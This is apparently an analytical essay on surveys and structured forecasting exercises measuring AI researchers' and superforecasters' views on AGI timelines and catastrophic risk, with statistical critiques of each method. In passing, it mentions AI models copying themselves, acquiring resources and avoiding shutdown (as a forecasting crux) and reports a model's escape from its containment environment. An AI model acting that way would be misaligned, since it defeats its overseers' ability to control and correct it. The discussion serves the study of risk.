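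Inviting a few critics would improve the discussion but hardly change the median. Suppose five more pessimists had come and each put the risk at 95%. The mean would have risen from 34% to 39%, but the median would have moved only two or three places up the ranked list of answers. If five sceptical academics had also come and answered 1%, the median would have returned to exactly 25%, but the standard deviation would have risen from 24 to 29 points. Leaving out groups at both extremes therefore hides disagreement more than it distorts the typical estimate.

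The groups missing from these meetings don't all hold extreme views, and some people wouldn't attend even if invited. Titotal pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is very far away has little reason to make a career in AI safety, and that AI ethicists would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. As a result, attendees' predicted dates for AGI are probably earlier and closer together than those of experts in general.

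One reader searched for the summit's name, found only the survey, and gave little weight to the views of anonymous experts. The organisers could settle part of the argument by publishing the guest list, as the Meta Coordination Forum's organisers largely did. This would not reveal anyone's answers.

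## Repeated surveys, and a panel that follows the same people

The best measurements of how views change come from surveys of broad groups of AI experts, in which people who work on safety or governance are a minority.

AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents whether they work on safety. However, in 2023 only 10.3% called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines "a particular interest", as nearly all safety researchers presumably would. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 119 of the 339 experts (35%) work on AI policy. Murphy and colleagues also counted 28% of respondents as having ties to effective altruism, meaning that their work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risks or that their employer had received funding connected with the movement. Both groups include many people who don't work on severe risks.

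### AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues received 738 responses in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, and compared them with 2016 answers to the same questions.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
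| Median probability of an "extremely good" long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| People giving an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |
| People who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

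The date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the roughly fourteen months before October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The date for occupations moved later by 28 years, then earlier by 48. Expected dates for specific, nearer tasks changed much less, moving earlier by an average of one year for the 32 tasks that appeared in both of the later surveys.

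These dates also depend on how the surveyors combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs, each made up of a year and a probability. The surveyors fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs and then average the curves. Adamczewski points out that both steps involve judgement calls (*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024).

In a chart of the forecasts, the band of uncertainty around the average is much thinner in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues warn against reading this as growing agreement. The band shows how precisely they know the average, and its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The 2023 sample was almost four times as large, so the band would have been about half as wide even if respondents disagreed as much as before.

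The median probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the share who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Together with the lower mean, this suggests that the most worried respondents in 2023 were closer to the middle than those in 2022, which would be a kind of convergence.

A change in who finished the survey could have produced the same pattern. In 2022, 73% of participants finished, compared with 95% in 2023. If people who thought the risk was negligible were more likely to give up in 2022, the average for that year was too high. The expansion from two publication venues to six is a less likely cause, because in 2023 respondents from the original two had similar opinions to the full sample.

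The 5% median is also very weak evidence of what safety researchers think. AI Impacts found the same median for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that worried specialists aren't inflating the result. But it also means that if every safety researcher in the sample doubled their estimate, the median would probably not change.

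AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The published trend therefore ends in 2023, before most of the progress that now shapes researchers' expectations.

### A panel that separates doubt from disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its panel in June 2025 and plans to continue roughly every month for at least three years. Besides the 119 policy researchers, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute pays experts up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy. The number of experts who completed the survey still fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% in the third.

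When the institute asks about a quantity, experts usually give a median along with a lower and an upper figure, each of which they think has a 25% chance of being passed. This separates two things that most surveys of the field can't tell apart: how much experts disagree and how unsure each of them is. The total variance of the combined forecasts is

average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance of the experts' mean forecasts.

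Across all such questions in the first three waves, 49% of the variance came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

For one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours in 2030 that people will do with help from generative AI. The combined forecast had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of the variance came from experts' own uncertainty. The typical expert's standard deviation was therefore about √(0.53 × 22²) = 16 points, and the standard deviation of the experts' means was about √(0.47 × 22²) = 15 points. If the experts had all agreed on the same mean but stayed as unsure, the combined standard deviation would have fallen only to 16 points.

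### Policy researchers and other experts

Murphy and colleagues found almost no differences between the four professions. They compared each pair of professions on 68 forecasts. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. The large disagreements on the panel are therefore mostly between people in the same profession, which is surprising if you think of economists as sceptics about AI and company staff as enthusiasts.

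It is weaker evidence that governance researchers think like everyone else. With groups of 76 and 119 people, a test like this will often miss a gap smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The policy group also mixes very different organisations. Some, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute, give close attention to severe risks, while others, such as AI Now and the Data & Society Research Institute, concentrate on harms that are already happening. If people at the first kind expected much faster progress than people at the second, the policy group as a whole could still look just like the economists.

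Another check has the same limitation. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited, so Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents' answers less weight, reducing their share to 12%. The overall results hardly changed. But even if this group had expected the share of all work hours assisted by AI to be 20 percentage points higher than other experts did, the reweighting would have lowered the mean by only (0.28 − 0.12) × 20 ≈ 3 points, which is easy to overlook when experts' means typically differ by 15 points.

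### The same question nine months later

In its first wave, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is level 10. Panelists divided 100% among levels 5 to 10, which gives each person an average level.

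The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, about two-thirds of those who took part in the early waves. The table gives the mean of their average levels, with the public for comparison.

| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
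| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The mean answer barely changed, but individual answers changed more. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer (one level is the distance from credit cards to electricity), 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. These changes mostly cancelled out, so a repeated survey with a new sample each time would have recorded only the small net rise.

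Some of those large moves are probably noise. The institute could estimate how much by repeating the question after a few weeks. Staying within one level isn't a sign of great stability, since it includes people who went from 7.2 to 8.1.

The published results don't include the spread of answers in either wave, so they can't settle whether the panel came closer to agreement, though they contain some hints that it did. The share of experts who gave level 8 more probability than any other level grew from 38% to 53%. The gap between experts and superforecasters also halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters moved further. (The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.)

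The first hint is weaker than it looks because experts who favour the same level can still expect very different futures. One might give 40% to level 8 and 35% to level 10, while another gives 40% to level 8 and 35% to level 6. Comparing the standard deviation of panelists' average levels in the two waves would answer the question directly, and the institute has the data to do this.

### AGI and catastrophe

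In the same 2026 wave, the institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a central date of 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a central date of 2047.

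The institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the date by which AGI will "occur", leaving out the condition that AGI arrives at all. Suppose an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. That expert's overall probability of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, and it would reach 50% around 2058 if it rises steadily between the 2050 and 2065 figures. The question was also about what the panel will agree on, and in 2025 the institute had misreported answers to that kind of question as ordinary probabilities.

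Even so, the experts' date is much later than the 2033 given by guests at the 2026 summit, although the guests' definition included physical work. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways, because a system that failed in a single occupation wouldn't meet it, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 17 years or more.

Wave 9, from May and June 2026, covered catastrophes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

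| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert thought AI would account for about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe this large if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

These answers help explain why researchers' overall estimates of risk differ so much. Two experts could accept every number in the table and still reach very different totals. Ignoring scenarios between slow and rapid, an expert who sees a 10% chance of rapid progress would put the overall risk by 2100 at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%, while one who sees a 90% chance would put it at 9.2%. Their estimates differ by a factor of about three, although they disagree only about how fast AI will improve. Most surveys of safety researchers ask only for the total,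 so readers can't tell when a disagreement about risk comes from a disagreement about speed.

Panelists also disagreed about the danger itself. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists expected rapid progress to leave society less time to adapt, but some thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Panelists were less optimistic about avoiding those smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

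The table isn't comparable with surveys about existential catastrophe. A disaster that kills 10% of people may leave humanity's long-term potential intact, while a permanent dictatorship might kill far fewer and still count as existential.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The institute can score its panelists' predictions because most of its questions have answers that people can look up. Experts underestimated AI on several of the first questions to be answered.

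In late 2025, the median expert thought the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The error is a little less striking than the percentages suggest, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models at the time of the survey had solved three between them.

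The panel's forecast about mathematics is a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts in August and September 2025 on whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The median forecast was a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026, AI produced or helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

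One surprise can't prove that 20% was wrong, because things with a 20% chance do happen. The early date makes it more telling. If an expert thought a solution was equally likely in each of the 63 or so months from the survey to the end of 2030, the chance of one in the first fourteen was

1 − 0.8^(14/63) ≈ 5%.

For the quarter of experts who had given a probability of at least 50% by 2030, the same calculation gives about 14%. So the date would have surprised even these more optimistic experts, though less. Many of them had relied on Google DeepMind's statement that it was close to solving a different Millennium problem, about the flow of fluids. One expert with a low forecast had cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

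An AI model nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast for task length before the survey closed. In the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest software task that an AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

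If the length of tasks AI completes with 80% success keeps doubling about every six months, AI would have passed the experts' year-end forecast in early June and would reach about seven and a half hours by the end of December. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

Other forecasts are harder to judge. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but an expert who had predicted government intervention might still reasonably see it as confirmation.

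The panelists gave their estimates for AGI and catastrophe before most of this year's advances, including the proof. After these surprises, panelists who doubted rapid progress have more reason to change their forecasts than those who expected it. The answers may therefore move closer together when the institute repeats those questions, even if panelists still disagree about what rapid progress would lead to.

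### How safety researchers differ from other AI researchers

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 responded (10%). They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for seven of the nine.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
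|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
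| Advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), so they almost certainly come from seven people. Even with so few people, the gaps on the first two statements are too large for chance to explain easily, but those on the last two are small enough to be noise. Such a small group can't represent the field, especially since most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship.

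Academics and industry staff mostly agreed that their colleagues should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and few thought safety work was a waste of time. They differed from the safety researchers mainly over how close the danger is and whether an off switch would deal with it.

Field concludes that experts fall into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. His evidence is that certain beliefs tend to go together, such as that future AI systems will have no goals of their own and that people can turn them off. But the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between these two outlooks, with most of them somewhere in the middle. And among the safety researchers who answered in August 2020, the correlations were weak.

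Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. (The abstract puts the share who had heard of it at 21%, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) Field suggests explaining the basic concepts better. That will help if ignorance causes the lack of concern, but people may also know little about the risk because they find it implausible and so have little reason to read about it.

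The gap appears larger in views on the pace of progress. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 5% of respondents said "much slower" progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 30% chose "somewhat slower". A few months later, more than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's open survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio's statement may have attracted people who tend to agree with whatever they read, but that could hardly explain a difference this large.

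### Asking what worries people most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, so the question didn't prompt them to think about extinction, as surveys that ask for its probability do. The team ran the survey in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses.

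| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, such as using AI incorrectly | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy. They also criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and for asking about human extinction in a way that excluded other ideas of risk.

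AI Impacts has criticised O'Donovan and colleagues' survey in return, partly for its response rate, which it gives as 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give the rate as 7.6%. The higher figure includes everyone who started the survey (7,595 of the 99,516 people contacted), while the lower one includes only the 4,260 people (4.3%) in the results. Neither figure shows whether the people who answered were unusually worried or relaxed.

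The two surveys' results are compatible. In 2023, 58% of AI Impacts' respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Someone who gives extinction only a 5% chance may well worry more about false information, which is already spreading. AI Impacts' respondents showed the same pattern when they rated a list of dangers. 86% thought false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, a higher share than for any other item.

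The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Many safety researchers would count a loss of control over AI or a permanent concentration of power as a route to existential catastrophe. Adding those two categories gives about 11%, or slightly less if some answers belonged to more than one category. Some answers about malicious use may also have concerned weapons that could kill billions of people.

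If a survey switched from one kind of question to the other between rounds, the share of researchers who seemed concerned about extinction could fall from more than half to 3% even if no one changed their mind.

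## Exercises in which experts discuss and revise their answers

People who answer a survey rarely have to defend their answers to someone who disagrees. If experts' estimates differ because they know different things, sharing what they know should bring their estimates closer together. Any disagreement that remains must have another cause, perhaps different starting assumptions or a reluctance to change their minds.

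The mathematician Robert Aumann proved an extreme version of this idea. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs. The paper also mentions doubts about applying the theorem to real disputes, particularly because people may start from different probabilities.

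For example, suppose Ana and Ben both start by giving an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ana reads a study whose result is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so her odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. Ben reads a study with equally strong evidence against a catastrophe, so his odds become 1 to 36, or 3%. If each then reads the other's study, both return to 10%.

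But if Ana starts at 25% and Ben at 0.1%, and both read Ana's study, Ana rises to 57% and Ben to 0.4%. Her odds are 333 times his both before and after. Shared evidence can't change that ratio as long as they agree on how strong the evidence is, although enough of it would push both of them close to 0% or 100%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other. It ran from June to October and had 169 participants, about 30 of whom were AI experts. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams through four stages to refine their forecasts and the reasons for them. The institute gave prizes for good written reasons and, because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, also rewarded participants for correctly predicting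 each other's answers.

The table gives the final medians. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and "extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
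| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

After four months of discussion, the AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that "neither side materially moved the other's views". The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

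Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion of the announcement, one doubted that comment threads could handle such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another said they often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and never got to know their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people more stubborn. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many experts weren't there to persuade anyone by the end.

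The institute also tested whether the two sides disagreed mainly about when AGI would arrive. In a closing survey, it asked people to assume AGI by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters who responded gave a median of 1%. Without that assumption, their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225%. The AI experts' medians were 6% with the assumption and 2% without it. Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate.

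However, the closing question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. In the main tournament, the median superforecaster had already given extinction from any cause a 1% chance, so assuming AGI by 2070 may have made little difference to superforecasters' estimates. Still, a sixfold gap remained when everyone made that assumption, so disagreement about timelines can't fully explain the gap.

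The two groups agreed much more about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among various risks to humanity, both gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the closing survey, when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

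The tournament included 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
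|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These results are a reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI improves, but they are much weaker evidence about who is right on extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. People's accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk, so the results don't support either the worried or the unworried.

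The next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Critics of the tournament suspected that participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration with fewer people and much more contact. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

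The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for concern and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

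Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the world population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It excluded a permanent dictatorship over a large, productive population.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
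|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but the discussions probably caused little of this. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than expected after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the debate, about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The sceptics didn't move in a common direction, since their median rose while their mean fell. A comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without discussion would have shown how much of the narrowing was due to events.

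The sceptics had heard more of the other side's case, yet their estimates moved far less in percentage points. This was almost unavoidable because they started so low. A sceptic who went from 0.1% to 1% would have raised their estimate tenfold but narrowed the gap between the groups by less than one percentage point.

Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement. In a closing survey, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, though some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them. In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger said he saw no evidence that participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours, but the exercise can't rule out that more time would have helped.

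### What would change their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250, and everyone made forecasts on the most promising 33.

A good crux has to be reasonably likely to come out either way, and the answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because the two possibilities must average out to what the person believes now:

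0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

The same rule limits how much sceptics can expect their estimates to change. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't think it more than 10% likely that their estimate will ever reach 1%, because 10% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The worried participants would become less worried if it didn't happen, because AI would have improved for years without this danger appearing. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage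 points to 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

Many of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. The questions most likely to change the worried participants' forecasts were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI abilities was a weak crux for both groups. A superforecaster who was badly wrong about AI's performance at the mathematics Olympiad could therefore keep the same estimate of extinction risk without contradicting what they had said about how they would update.

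The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger and distrusted theoretical arguments. An OpenAI model's escape from its containment environment in July 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although the crux required an evaluator's finding about several specific abilities. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether events like this have changed their views.

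### Differences in timing and in outlook

The two sides agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically important fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making people's lives very unhappy.

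Karger takes this as a sign that much of the disagreement is about timing. The question changed both the period and the outcomes, so their effects can't be separated from it alone. But another question kept the 2100 deadline and asked about AI killing more than 60% of people, and the medians were still 1% and 32%. This suggests that the longer period narrowed the gap more than the milder outcomes did, although none of the questions about 2100 included widespread unhappiness. The participants also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

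Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement partly to differences in general outlook. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly and that many separate things would have to go wrong before everyone died. The worried participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

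These differences didn't always lead to different views on policy. One sceptic called 1% "a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The Delphi method lets experts exchange views without meeting, so that nobody defers to more famous or outspoken participants. Each expert first answers alone and explains why. The organisers then send everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and reasons. The experts can revise their answers, and the organisers repeat the process for a set number of rounds. This spreads arguments and can also resolve disagreements that arise only because people understood a question differently.

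Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 (79%) completed all three. In the later rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers, other experts' comments, and summaries of those comments.

The experts rated the severity of only those of the 24 risks that they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100% among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They did this once assuming that governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

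| The five highest-ranked risks | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
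| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The five risks are nearly tied on average severity, but their chances of catastrophe differ much more. False information is near the top mainly because experts expected it to do a lot of moderate harm. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic measures, only five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), but none of the 24 fell below 5%. The survey didn't define the measures in detail, so experts may have had very different policies in mind.

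A "catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to democracy or privacy. That is far below both an existential catastrophe and the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people. The tournament's higher threshold helps explain why its AI experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 only a 0.35% chance.

Experts also rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible those groups are for dealing with it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median vulnerability of 5 (extreme), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 (moderate). Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

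Their consensus rule makes some of this difference inevitable, because it requires more than 60% of answers (or 50%, according to the supplement) to be exactly on the median. If the median is 5, the highest option, at least half the experts must have answered 5, so the item has almost met the requirement, whereas the median can be 3 even if hardly anyone answered 3.

Repeated rounds didn't clear up every misunderstanding. When experts rated who is responsible for AI welfare (the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient), some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people.

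The paper's main text doesn't compare the spread of answers in September with the spread in November, so it doesn't show whether the experts converged. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, which could settle this if it includes the answers from each round. The comparison would need to include only the people who completed all three rounds, so that the 58 who left don't distort the result.

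### Persuasion, conformity and stubbornness

| | Tournament | Adversarial collaboration | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Participants | 169 | 22 | 272 |
| Contact | Written discussion in teams | Forum and video calls | Anonymous summaries and comments |
| Estimate | AI extinction by 2100 | AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophic harm from each risk by 2030 |
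| Movement | Neither side moved the other much | Medians of 25% and 0.10% became 20% and 0.12% | No comparison of rounds in the main text |

Even if the Delphi data do show answers moving closer together, persuasion would be only one possible reason. Experts may also move towards the group average without hearing any arguments. Suppose five experts answer 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%, and then see only that the average is 20%. If each moves 30% of the way towards it, the new answers are 9.5%, 13%, 16.5%, 27% and 34%, and the mean absolute deviation falls from 12 percentage points to 8.4.

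The average is still 20%, which suggests that the comments contained few strong arguments new to most of the group, since such arguments would usually move the average. But good arguments on opposite sides could also have cancelled out. A better test would be to randomly show some experts only the numbers and others only the comments. If the numbers alone produced just as much narrowing, the comments probably persuaded few people. Saeri and colleagues showed everyone both. They also filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

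Moving towards the average can be reasonable, since the views of well-informed colleagues are evidence. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence rather than simply conform. But if everyone moves towards the average because of their colleagues' views, the narrower spread adds no new information about the risk.

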